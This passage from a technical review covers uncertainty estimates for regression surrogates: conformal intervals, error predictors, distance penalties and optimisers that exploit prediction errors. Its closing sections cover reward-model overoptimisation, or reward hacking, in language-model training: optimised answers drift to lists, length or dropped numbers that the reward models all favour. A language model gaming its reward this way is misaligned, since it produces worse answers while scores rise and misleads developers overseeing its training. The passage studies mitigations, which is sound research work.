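| Flat after 28 days | 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 and 5.4 | 90% and 90% | 5.4 |
| Growing after 28 days | 1, 3, 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 and 5.4 | 90% and 90% | 18 |
| Backwards | 3, 1, 1 | 4.8 | 14.4 and 4.8 | 100% and 80% | 4.8 |

Average coverage is 90% in every row, even for the backwards divisor, whose intervals are widest where the errors are smallest. The flat and growing divisors are identical at 7 and 28 days, so calibration data from those ages can't distinguish them. If the error at 90 days is 15 MPa, the growing divisor's interval contains the true strength, while the flat divisor's interval misses it by a wide margin. An ensemble of trees would behave like the flat divisor, and a Gaussian process would behave more like the growing one until it reached its default variance.

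Even a divisor that grows may grow too slowly. For the straight line fitted to a parabola, the 90th percentile of the normalised scores is about 10.5. Dividing by the bootstrap spread therefore widens the interval at $x = 3$ from ±0.119 to ±0.86, but the error there is 6.17, about seven times the half-width.

Badkul and Xie (2025), in *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, tested normalised intervals on predictions of how strongly drug-like molecules bind to proteins. Their network, TESSERA, sends each molecule to several sub-networks, called experts. One version normalises the intervals by the experts' disagreement, and another by the noise the experts predict. The test used 90% intervals on molecules with new core structures.

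| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-width conformal | 0.91 | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| TESSERA, two versions | 0.91 and 0.91 | 4.03 and 4.76 | 0.64 and 0.58 |
| eMOSAIC, based on distance | 0.64 | 2.01 | 0.74 |

The ranking error measures how much the order of the interval widths differs from the order of the actual errors, so lower is better. TESSERA's intervals ranked the errors better than the alternatives did, but their coverage was no better than that of constant-width intervals. Since constant-width intervals also kept their coverage, the errors on new structures can't have been much larger than those on the calibration molecules. The test therefore doesn't show whether expert disagreement maintains coverage when constant-width intervals fail. Wang and colleagues' drug-target tests suggest that it may not, since intervals scaled by ensemble spread fell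 short of their intended coverage in new molecular clusters.

Calibration multiplies every width by the same factor, so it can't change the ranking. The experts' two signals had ranking errors of 0.58 and 0.64 both before and after calibration, but before calibration they covered only 48% and 40% of outcomes.

### Widths that grow with distance

Badkul's *eMOSAIC* clusters the training molecules by their internal features in the network, then estimates the uncertainty for each new molecule from its Mahalanobis distance. In Badkul and Xie's comparison, its intervals were about half as wide as the conformal ones and covered 64% of outcomes instead of 90%. They attribute the narrow intervals to a lack of robust calibration, but better calibration would not have improved the ranking, which was only slightly better than that of a constant width.

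Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation under Limited Data*, let the width depend on distance and try to make it large enough everywhere. Their method can start from any model that predicts a distribution, or a range of distributions, for the outcome:

1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance $r$ of every input from the training data.
2. Choose calibration cases across the whole range of distances, with extra cases near the edge, and measure the discrepancy between each prediction and the observed outcome. For a single predicted number, this is the absolute error.
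3. Fit two polynomials in $r$, one above all the discrepancies and one below, as close together as possible.
4. For a new input no farther away than the farthest training case, use the midpoint of the two polynomials. For a more distant input, use the upper one.
5. Widen the prediction to include every distribution within that discrepancy of the original.

They tested this on eight public datasets, split by distance so that the test data included cases far from the training data. The method covered every outcome in all eight, for both familiar and distant inputs. The next table gives the average width of the predictions as a multiple of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcomes. The last column shows the widths for a Bayesian neural network without the widening.

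| Dataset | Width, familiar inputs | Width, distant inputs | Coverage without widening, distant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht hulls | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| Boston house prices | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.94 |
| Robot arm | 4.1 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| Heating and cooling of buildings | 3.3 | 6.4 | 1.00 |
| Wine quality | 3.4 | 8.6 | 1.00 |
| Concrete | 2.5 | 13.0 | 0.99 |
| Power plant | 65 | 75 | 1.00 |
| Ship's gas turbine | 235 | 242 | 1.00 |

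Always predicting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of outcomes, whatever the input, would give a width of 1 and cover 90% of all outcomes. For distant inputs, every average width in the table is greater than 1. An engineer learns nothing about the strength of a mix or the state of a turbine from a prediction 13 or 242 times as wide as that range, even if it covers every outcome. The network without widening already covered at least 99% of distant outcomes on six of the eight datasets, so there was little coverage left to gain.

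The change in width can still warn users of distant inputs. Predictions for concrete became five times as wide for these inputs, but those for the ship's turbine widened by only 3%, which would hardly have helped a user tell distant inputs from familiar ones.

The polynomials also have to extrapolate, because the calibration cases determine the upper curve only over the range they cover. Beyond that range, its growth depends on the degree of the polynomial. In a toy test on $y = x^3$, with 40 training points between −4 and 4, the band contained the cubic as far out as −8 and 8. The upper curve grew fast enough in this test, but it may not for another function.

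### Learning the width from past errors

Distance and spread stand in for the size of the error, but a modeller can also learn that size directly from held-out cases. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, do this inside the conformal procedure. Their method, EPICSCORE, divides the calibration set in two. On one half, it fits a Bayesian model that predicts a whole distribution of errors at each input. On the other, it replaces each error with its position in the predicted distribution, a number between 0 and 1, and takes the $k$-th smallest position, $t$. In symbols, the half-width at a new input is

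$$F^{-1}(t \mid x),$$

the error at position $t$ in the distribution predicted for $x$.

For example, let $t$ be 0.9. If the Bayesian model predicts that errors at some input are normally distributed with a mean of 3 MPa and a standard deviation of 1 MPa, the half-width is 4.3 MPa. If its training data include few similar cases and the standard deviation is 4 MPa instead, the half-width is 8.1 MPa. The conformal guarantee still holds for ordinary cases, whichever Bayesian model the user picks.

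Cabezas and colleagues used the Winkler score to compare EPICSCORE with other conformal methods on 13 datasets. When the starting score was the absolute error, the version with a neural network and dropout beat constant-width intervals on 12 of the 13, by 1.5% to 32%. It also beat the Gaussian process version on 12 datasets. But all the splits were random, so these results can't show which of the two versions would give wide enough intervals outside the data. Cabezas and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work.

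Chemists had already built separate models to predict error. In the early 2010s Robert Sheridan, a chemist at the drug company Merck, fitted random forests to the prediction errors of other random forests. The inputs included the similarity to the nearest training molecule, the spread among the trees and the predicted value itself. Founti (2019), in *Uncertainty estimation for QSAR models using machine learning methods*, compared error models built on descriptions of the molecules with ones built on measures of the applicability domain. Founti trained the error models on cross-validation errors and used the errors they predicted to scale conformal intervals, so the predicted error is the divisor in the normalised score. How well the error models worked depended on the quality of the original model and on bias in the laboratory measurements.

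### DEUP: error minus noise

Ensemble spread misses errors that all members share, such as those of the lines fitted to a parabola. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP* (short for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction), address this by defining a model's uncertainty as its expected error beyond unavoidable noise. For squared error, the expected loss at an input is

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(f(x) - \mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{excess}},$$

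where $\mu(x)$ is the true average outcome. The excess is large whenever the model is wrong, whether or not an ensemble would disagree.

DEUP estimates it in these steps:

1. Divide the training data into parts, and fit the model on all parts but one.
2. For every case in the remaining part, record the model's loss, the density of the training data at that input and the variance of an ensemble there.
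3. Repeat with different divisions until there are enough cases.
4. Train an error predictor to give the loss from the density, the variance and, optionally, the input itself.
5. For a new input, subtract an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss. Repeated measurements can provide this estimate. Without one, use the predicted loss as a cautious upper value.

The density and the variance matter because the final model trains on more data than the models in step 1. An input that was unfamiliar to an earlier model may be familiar to the final one, and its density and variance reflect the change. Lahlou and colleagues found that an error predictor given only the input was unreliable. Adding the input to the density and variance helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

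They tested DEUP on photographs with a network that recognised ten kinds of animals and vehicles. In step 1, they left whole classes out of training to create unfamiliar cases for the error predictor. They then tested it on pictures of house numbers. DEUP ranked the errors on these pictures slightly better than a deep ensemble did, with a rank correlation with the actual loss of 0.426 compared with 0.381. It was no better than the ensemble at recognising unusual inputs, as both separated house numbers from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.933.

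In a regression test on how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, Lahlou and colleagues found that the ensemble's error bars were consistently too small, while DEUP's had the right order of magnitude. Getting the scale right may be the more useful gain, because ensembles often rank errors well but misjudge their size.

### A trust score for gas turbines

In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) faced a harder version of the problem because they wanted to predict nitrogen oxide emissions for 57 turbines but had emission measurements for only one. Siemens Energy, which employs Hackney, partly funded the work.

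Their error predictor takes four inputs: the Mahalanobis distance in the network's internal features, the total predicted uncertainty, the ensemble spread, and a confidence value that the network learns along with its emission predictions. The training target for the confidence is $e^{-|\text{error}|/5}$, so it is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0.37 for an error of 5 units. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, learn to map the four inputs to an expected absolute error, using held-out data from the measured turbine. Potts and colleagues convert the expected error to a trust score from 0 to 100 and three levels of trust.

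| Trust level | Cases, measured turbine | Mean error | Cases, other turbines | Mean distance, other turbines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,401 | 0.22 | 111,652 | 6.07 |
| Medium | 68 | 0.77 | 128,825 | 6.87 |
| Low | 4 | 1.11 | 9,346 | 5.95 |

On the measured turbine, the error rises as trust falls, but the error for low trust is based on four cases. Over half of the cases from the other turbines have medium or low trust, compared with about 1% on the measured one. The score therefore reacts to the change of turbine. Nobody measured the other turbines' emissions, so it is unknown whether the score identifies the bad predictions there.

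Potts and colleagues also report that keeping only the 10% of predictions with the highest learned confidence cut the average error on the measured turbine from 0.202 to 0.070. The published comparison doesn't measure how much the other three signals add, so it is not evidence for combining the signals.

### PAGER: sorting cases without an error predictor

*PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2024) combines two signals without training a model on past errors. Both come from one network trained by "anchoring". The network receives a random training input $r$, the anchor, and the difference $x - r$ in place of the input $x$, and learns to give the same prediction whichever anchor it gets. The spread of its predictions over different anchors is used as the uncertainty.

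For the second signal, they reverse the roles. The new input becomes the anchor, and the network has to predict the outcome of a training case, which is known:

$$\text{non-conformity}(x) = \max_{r} \big| y_r - F([x,\, r - x]) \big|.$$

The network would start from a new 90-day concrete specimen and predict the strength of one in the training set, such as a 7-day specimen. A large error suggests that the new specimen doesn't fit the relation the network has learned. In practice, about 100 training cases are enough.

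PAGER calls the lowest quarter of a test batch "low" on each signal, the highest quarter "high" and the rest "moderate". It then sorts the cases into four risk regimes:

| Uncertainty | Low or moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Ordinary | Low risk |
| Moderate | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

Thiagarajan and colleagues compared PAGER with DEUP on nine regression datasets. They withheld a range of outcomes from training, either a gap between the 30th and 60th percentiles or the upper tail above the 70th. A miss is a case sorted as ordinary or low risk whose error is among the largest fifth. A false alarm is a case sorted as moderate or high risk whose error is among the smallest fifth. Random sorting would give 20% for both. These are averages over the nine datasets:

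| Test | Misses, DEUP | Misses, PAGER | False alarms, DEUP | False alarms, PAGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the outcomes | 12.1% | 6.3% | 13.6% | 6.7% |
| Upper tail withheld | 12.6% | 4.9% | 11.4% | 4.7% |

PAGER had fewer misses on 17 of the 18 tests. In a separate test of predicting how far a picture had been rotated, each signal alone gave about 13% misses and 13% false alarms. Together they gave 10% misses and 5% false alarms, so most of the gain was in false alarms. This is some of the more direct evidence that fusing two signals can help a regression model.

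The regimes are relative to the batch, which limits their use. A quarter of every batch has "high" uncertainty, even if all the cases are ordinary, and a batch made up only of cases the model can't predict well would still contain some with "low" uncertainty. An engineer can use PAGER to decide which designs to check first, but needs an error predictor to estimate the expected size of an error.

### The error predictor has to extrapolate too

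An error predictor is itself a regression model. An input unlike the main model's training data is usually unlike the error predictor's training data too, so the predicted error is also an extrapolation.

The problem is clearest with trees. A random forest averages the errors in its training data, so it can never predict an error larger than the largest of them. Boosted trees can somewhat exceed that maximum because they add up many outputs, but their predictions also become constant beyond the last split. For the line fitted to a parabola between 0 and 1, held-out errors from the same range never exceed 0.167. A forest trained on them would predict at most 0.167 at $x = 3$, where the line's error is 6.17.

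Neural networks have no such ceiling, but their learned confidence can level off too. In Potts and colleagues' tests on the unmeasured turbines, average confidence fell from 0.59 at the smallest distances to 0.45 at distances of about 9, then stayed between 0.46 and 0.48 out to 16. They suggest that small samples made confidence less consistent at the largest distances. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plateau includes groups of 9,912 and 3,801 cases. The true errors might also level off there, but a user can't know without emission measurements.

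One reply is to give the error predictor some practice at extrapolation, by training it on errors from regions that the modeller has deliberately left out. For the parabola, the modeller could fit a line to the data between 0 and 0.5 and record its errors between 0.5 and 1. These reach 0.54, much more than 0.167. If $d$ is the distance past the edge of the data, they follow the curve $d^2 + d/2 + 1/24$. The modeller then fits an error predictor with $d$ as its input and applies it to the final line, for which $x = 3$ is at $d = 2$:

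| Error predictor | Predicted error at $x = 3$ (actual error 6.17) |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | At most 0.54 |
| Straight line in $d$ | 2.0 |
| Quadratic in $d$ | 5.0 |

Leaving out a region helps in every row, but the result depends mostly on the form of the error predictor. The held-out errors extend only to $d = 0.5$, and within that range a straight-line error predictor is never off by more than about 0.04, so a modeller with noisy measurements would see little reason not to choose it. If the true function follows the fitted line beyond 1, the actual error is zero and the quadratic predictor is the worst of the three.

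Tests on real data give this reply moderate support. In DEUP's photograph test, the error predictor was trained on animals and vehicles missing from the main model's training data, and it still ranked errors on house numbers slightly better than an ensemble did. In the drug-target tests of Wang and colleagues, calibrating on molecular clusters absent from training improved coverage on different new clusters. But after this calibration, simple intervals scaled by the ensemble spread did as well as the learned combination of signals.

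When Thiagarajan and colleagues gave DEUP extra calibration data, its misses fell from 19% to 13% on a drug dataset with 32,000 inputs, and from 15% to 5% on the picture rotations. Even so, DEUP missed more than PAGER did without the extra data. The extra data probably came from the shift itself, which would make the test easier than real use. A modeller who leaves out old concrete to prepare for cold concrete has no data from the shift the model will face.

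The other reply is to build the growth in, so that the output has to worsen with distance whatever the error predictor has learned. Sharpe and Hansman (2025), in *NeuralFoil*, do this in a surrogate for XFoil, a program that calculates the flow of air around a wing section. XFoil sometimes fails to reach a solution, so NeuralFoil learns a confidence value from whether XFoil succeeded at similar inputs. The formula is

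$$\text{confidence}(x) = \sigma\big(\text{raw output}(x) - d_M(x)^2\big),$$

where $d_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the training data and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Far from the data, the network's raw output changes at most linearly with distance, because of the type of units it uses. The squared distance grows faster, so subtracting it drives the confidence toward zero in every direction. Suppose the raw output is $30 + 2d_M$. At a distance of 10 it is 50, which without the distance term would give a confidence of practically 1. Subtracting the squared distance, 100, gives −50 and a confidence of practically 0. Sharpe and Hansman also subtract the squared distance during training, so the network learns to offset it where there are data. In the 25-dimensional input space, the squared distance averages 25 over the training inputs,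 so the raw output at a typical training input has to exceed 25 for the confidence to exceed one half.

This guarantees that the confidence falls with distance, but not how quickly. Sharpe and Hansman gave the distance term a weight of 1 and describe the best weight as an open question. A larger weight would make the confidence fall sooner, including for designs that NeuralFoil predicts well. The confidence is also trained to predict whether XFoil finds a solution, not how large NeuralFoil's error is. High confidence therefore means that XFoil would probably have found a solution, but NeuralFoil's prediction of it may still be wrong.

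Chen and Ferson's intervals used the forced growth to cover the error as well as signal it. They contained every outcome but were often too wide to be useful. A distance term is therefore better for lowering a confidence score or triggering a check than for estimating how large an error will be. It also inherits the weaknesses of the Mahalanobis distance, so in a gap between two clusters it may barely change the confidence, which then depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

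## When an optimiser chooses the inputs

Engineers often use a surrogate to search through thousands of designs for the one with the best predicted value, and then rely on the prediction for that design. Such a search tends to pick designs whose predicted values are better than their true values. If an indicator screens the designs first, the search tends to pick designs whose prediction errors the indicator missed.

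### The highest prediction is usually an overestimate

Suppose many concrete mixes all have a true strength of 40 MPa, and a surrogate's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 MPa. With a large calibration set, the 90% interval is ±4.9 MPa. Because the mixes are equally strong, the one with the highest prediction has the largest upward error.

| Mixes searched | Average error of the highest prediction (MPa) | Chance that its 90% interval contains the truth |
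|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 60% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.7 | Practically 0 |

Every mix comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, so a distance score is not expected to flag the chosen one. Exchangeability fails only because the engineer picks the mix with the highest prediction. With 19 calibration cases, a mix drawn at random has a 1/20 probability of having a larger upward error than all of them. For the mix with the highest prediction among 20, that probability is 20/39, or about one half, because the largest of all 39 errors is equally likely to belong to any case and 20 of the cases are candidates.

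Real designs differ in true value, which weakens the effect. The share of the winner's predicted lead that is error, on average, is

$$\frac{\text{variance of the errors}}{\text{variance of the errors} + \text{variance of the true values}}$$

when both are normally distributed. If true strengths also have a standard deviation of 3 MPa, half of the lead is real. Even so, the best of 1,000 predictions is 6.9 MPa too high on average, and its interval contains the truth only about one time in five.

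An indicator can perform well on random cases and still fail in a search. Suppose one in 1,000 of the equally strong mixes described earlier has its strength overpredicted by 20 MPa, and an indicator flags 95% of these. If an engineer picks at random from the mixes that pass, the chance of getting one with the large error is only about one in 20,000. But if an optimiser searches 100,000 mixes for the highest predicted strength, about 100 have the error and about five of those pass. Their predicted strength of 60 MPa is higher than that of any ordinary mix, so the optimiser chooses one of them whenever at least one passes, which happens in 99% of such searches.

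### Choosing glider wings

*Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari, 2025) used all three signals in one search. Its surrogate was an ensemble of five networks, trained on part of a database of 150,000 runs of Tornado, a fast program that calculates a wing's lift, drag and loads.

They normalised the conformal intervals by the ensemble spread, scoring each calibration case by its largest ratio of error to spread over the 14 outputs that mattered for the design. The 95% quantile of these scores was 3.34 overall. Across four bands of distance from the training data, it rose from 2.85 in the nearest band to 5.96 in the farthest. The errors therefore grew faster with distance than the spread did, so distance added information about the errors beyond that in the spread.

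On 12,000 test cases from extreme regions of the data, the single quantile covered all 14 outputs in 74% of cases, compared with 91% for the banded quantiles, whose intervals were 55% wider. Fath Lipaei and colleagues used the single quantile in the search and kept the bands as a diagnostic. They also barred the optimiser from any point whose mean distance to its 20 nearest training points exceeded 1.381, the 95th percentile of that distance among calibration cases.

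Fath Lipaei and colleagues searched 16,384 wing shapes at three speeds, judging each wing by the unfavourable ends of its intervals, such as the highest plausible drag. They chose 20 of the 2,998 wings that met every constraint, and fixed this choice before running Tornado on each wing at all three speeds. The 95% intervals contained all 14 outputs in 58 of the 60 runs, whereas the ensemble's uncalibrated intervals did so in 10. All 60 runs met the design constraints.

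The surrogate underestimated drag in both misses, and a search for low drag favours that kind of error. However, neither wing was selected for low drag, and two misses are fewer than the three expected without any selection.

Selection probably did little harm because the surrogate was accurate. Its typical error on the new runs was about 2% of the variation in the true outputs, so the search ranked the wings mostly by their true values. The 20 wings also included several that Fath Lipaei and colleagues chose for variety. They ran no comparison search without the distance limit, so the limit's contribution is unknown. They note that the chosen wings are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, and they present the 58 of 60 result as an empirical check rather than a guarantee.

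### Changing the plan when the alarm goes off

A planner can also respond to an alarm by no longer using the prediction. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, tested this on a simulated car that has to pass a pedestrian. Ten small networks predict where the pedestrian will go, and the alarm goes off when their disagreement exceeds a conformal threshold. The car replans every few time steps:

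1. If there is no alarm, it plans a path around the ensemble's average prediction.
2. If there is an alarm, it ignores the prediction and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

In some runs the pedestrian behaved normally, and in others suddenly ran at the car. The alarm detected 91.3% of the abnormal behaviour, with a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. With the alarm, the car never hit the pedestrian in 20 simulations, and it got past in 60% of the normal runs. A planner that always used the ensemble's predictions got past in 70% of the normal runs but hit pedestrians who ran at it. A planner that always planned for the worst case never hit anyone but consistently failed to reach its goal.

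Contreras and colleagues also tried the alarm on Trajectron++, a larger prediction model, and flagged a trajectory if any step exceeded the threshold. This detected 91.7% of the abnormal trajectories but also flagged 13.9% of the normal ones, as expected when every step is another chance for a false alarm.

The fallback is useful because it does not depend on the model that has become unreliable. But the car's plan is not an input to the ensemble, so the planner cannot steer towards inputs on which the networks agree but are wrong. The test therefore supports switching plans after an alarm, but it does not show that the alarm would still work if an optimiser could search for such inputs.

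### Reward models and the penalty on disagreement

Developers of language models run such searches routinely. They train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score new answers. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. With either method, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

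*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ensembles prevent overoptimisation. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgment, first labelling the training data and later judging the results. The researchers trained five smaller reward models on these labels with different seeds and combined their scores in three ways. The table shows the combined scores for three invented answers with true qualities of 1, 1.8 and 1.

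| Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.8 from all five | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 from all five | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The mean ranks the first answer above the second because one model is badly wrong. The other two rules correct this ranking, but none of the three corrects the error that all five models make on the last answer.

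Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula. For $K$ models with scores $r_k$, it is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k/\beta}\Big).$$

The formula gives the mean score when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is very small. In between, it is approximately the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. If every model gives the same score, the formula returns that score for any $\beta$, so it does not penalise an error that all the models share.

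Coste and colleagues found no overoptimisation with the two cautious rules in best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 answers per question. Taking the mean led to overoptimisation when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, a rate chosen to imitate disagreement among people. With these labels, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving the language model away from its starting point. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered quality. With the noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised their mean, but only by about 20% when training also penalised the variance. Without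 the variance penalty, the optimiser moved towards answers on which the models disagreed.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and made five reward models from each, giving 25 for each task and size. On ordinary test data, the reward models' accuracy differed by only about one percentage point. The models disagreed much more about answers that an optimiser had selected, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

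In best-of-n summarisation, a larger reward model rated the selected summaries higher than the starting model's in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when an ensemble whose members shared pretraining did, and 90% when the members were pretrained separately. More varied members helped, but they did not stop the exploitation. After reinforcement learning against a varied ensemble, about half of the answers to general requests contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to members extrapolating in the same wrong direction far from the training data, as the carbon ensembles did.

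The choice of judge may explain part of the difference between the two studies. If a reward model that favours long answers is used in place of human judges, it can't reveal the same bias in an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar effect when a language model that had not been trained on the preference data detected more reward hacking than the judge that had.

Later work has reduced the computing resources ensembles need without removing shared errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers performed about as well as three separate models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged the answers of the model being trained. The reward curve was smoother than with one judge, but in long training runs the combined reward kept rising while accuracy on school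 mathematics problems fell.

Conformal intervals are another way to measure uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose reducing an answer's influence on training when its interval is wide. If the rewards in a group of answers have a true variance of 4 and one answer's reward has a noise variance of 36, the method multiplies that answer's influence by 4/(4 + 36), or a tenth. They compared their method with a deep ensemble on three datasets, using the half of the test answers that each method rated least uncertain. The mean squared errors were 0.387, 0.383 and 0.013 for their method, and 0.433, 0.473 and 0.110 for the ensemble. These tests used fixed answers, so they show better ranking on ordinary data but not resistance to an optimiser, and the paper leaves tests during training to future work.

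### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A distance penalty can lower a score even when all the reward models agree. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a second network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical answers. They used the second network's error on a new answer as a novelty score and subtracted it from the reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the method chose among 512 candidates.

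| Selection by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Varied reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus novelty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Lowest novelty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tasks, although the second network was trained only on school mathematics. On the two less familiar tasks, however, the penalty alone worked better still, so including the reward did harm. The combined score also did not stop overoptimisation on the reasoning tasks, where accuracy peaked at 18.5% with fewer candidates and fell to 11.0% with 512. Some of the gain may come from formatting, since in one example from Yu, Wu and Block the penalised answer was wrong and also lacked the required format.

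The versions of the second network that reproduced the features most accurately were not better detectors. They gave slightly lower final accuracy because they also reproduced the features of unusual answers well.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measure the Mahalanobis distance between an answer's internal features and those of the starting model's answers. They train the reward model to discard information unrelated to people's preferences, and report that hacked answers are then clear outliers by this distance across four language models and 15 datasets. They use the distance as a penalty during training and as an alarm, and measure how severe the hacking has become by the share of answers that are outliers.

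A language model's distance from its starting model can differ from its outputs' distance from the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares a penalty on distance from the starting model with a method that models the region where the reward model has data. This method avoided overoptimisation even when the language model moved far from its start, while the penalty failed at shorter distances.

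Disagreement between models can also rise as distance from the training data falls. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) prepared three versions of a language model with increasingly strong penalties for leaving the starting point, then trained each against three reward models. Versions prepared with stronger penalties gave answers closer to the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed more. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09, and the measure of accumulated reward hacking rose from 31 to 43 to 146.

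A distance alarm would have ranked these three versions in exactly the wrong order. But that order would arise by chance one time in six, and the measure of hacking is unstable. It counts only the moments when the normalised reward exceeded the normalised accuracy, although the difference was negative most of the time and once reached about −3 million. The result is a reason to record both signals, but it is weak evidence about how they usually relate.

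### More signals against more search

One argument for fused penalties is that an optimiser must then find an input that no signal flags, and such inputs are rarer. The concrete-mix example shows how much this helps. One mix in 1,000 still has an error of 20 MPa, and each signal misses 5% of these mixes.

| Screening | Searches of 100,000 mixes that end on a large error | Searches of 1,000,000 mixes that end on a large error |
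|---|---|---|
| One signal | 99% | Practically all |
| Two signals with independent misses | 22% | 92% |
| Two signals that miss the same mixes | 99% | Practically all |

Adding a second signal with independent misses has the same effect as making the search 20 times smaller. A larger search can undo this gain. Reinforcement learning can undo it faster than random search, because each step moves the language model towards whatever scored well in the previous step.

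The experiments broadly fit this account. Penalties worked well in the glider search and in best-of-n sampling with Coste and colleagues' simulated judge, but long training runs exposed errors that all the reward models shared. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that correcting one known bias of a reward model can redirect optimisation to another, and that a test on a fixed set of answers cannot reveal this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly argues that average scores on held-out data hide the errors among high-scoring answers, which affect training most.

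The case for combining signals is therefore strong when the search is limited and the signals use different information, as ensemble spread and distance between raw inputs do. The case against it is more convincing when the search is unlimited, because the optimiser can eventually find an input that the combined signal misses, even if such inputs are very rare.

Collecting new outcomes for the chosen inputs can partly correct this. An engineer can repeat the whole search on fresh random sets of candidates and simulate the winner of each search. The next winner is exchangeable with the earlier ones, so the engineer can use the earlier winners' errors to set a valid interval, though a finite 95% interval requires at least 19 earlier winners. For the 1,000 equally strong mixes, the engineer would see the average overestimate of 9.7 MPa in those errors. The method does not carry over directly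 to reinforcement learning, where every update changes the answers being tested, so developers need fresh human ratings as training proceeds. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles bring similar gains when developers keep retraining the reward models on such ratings.
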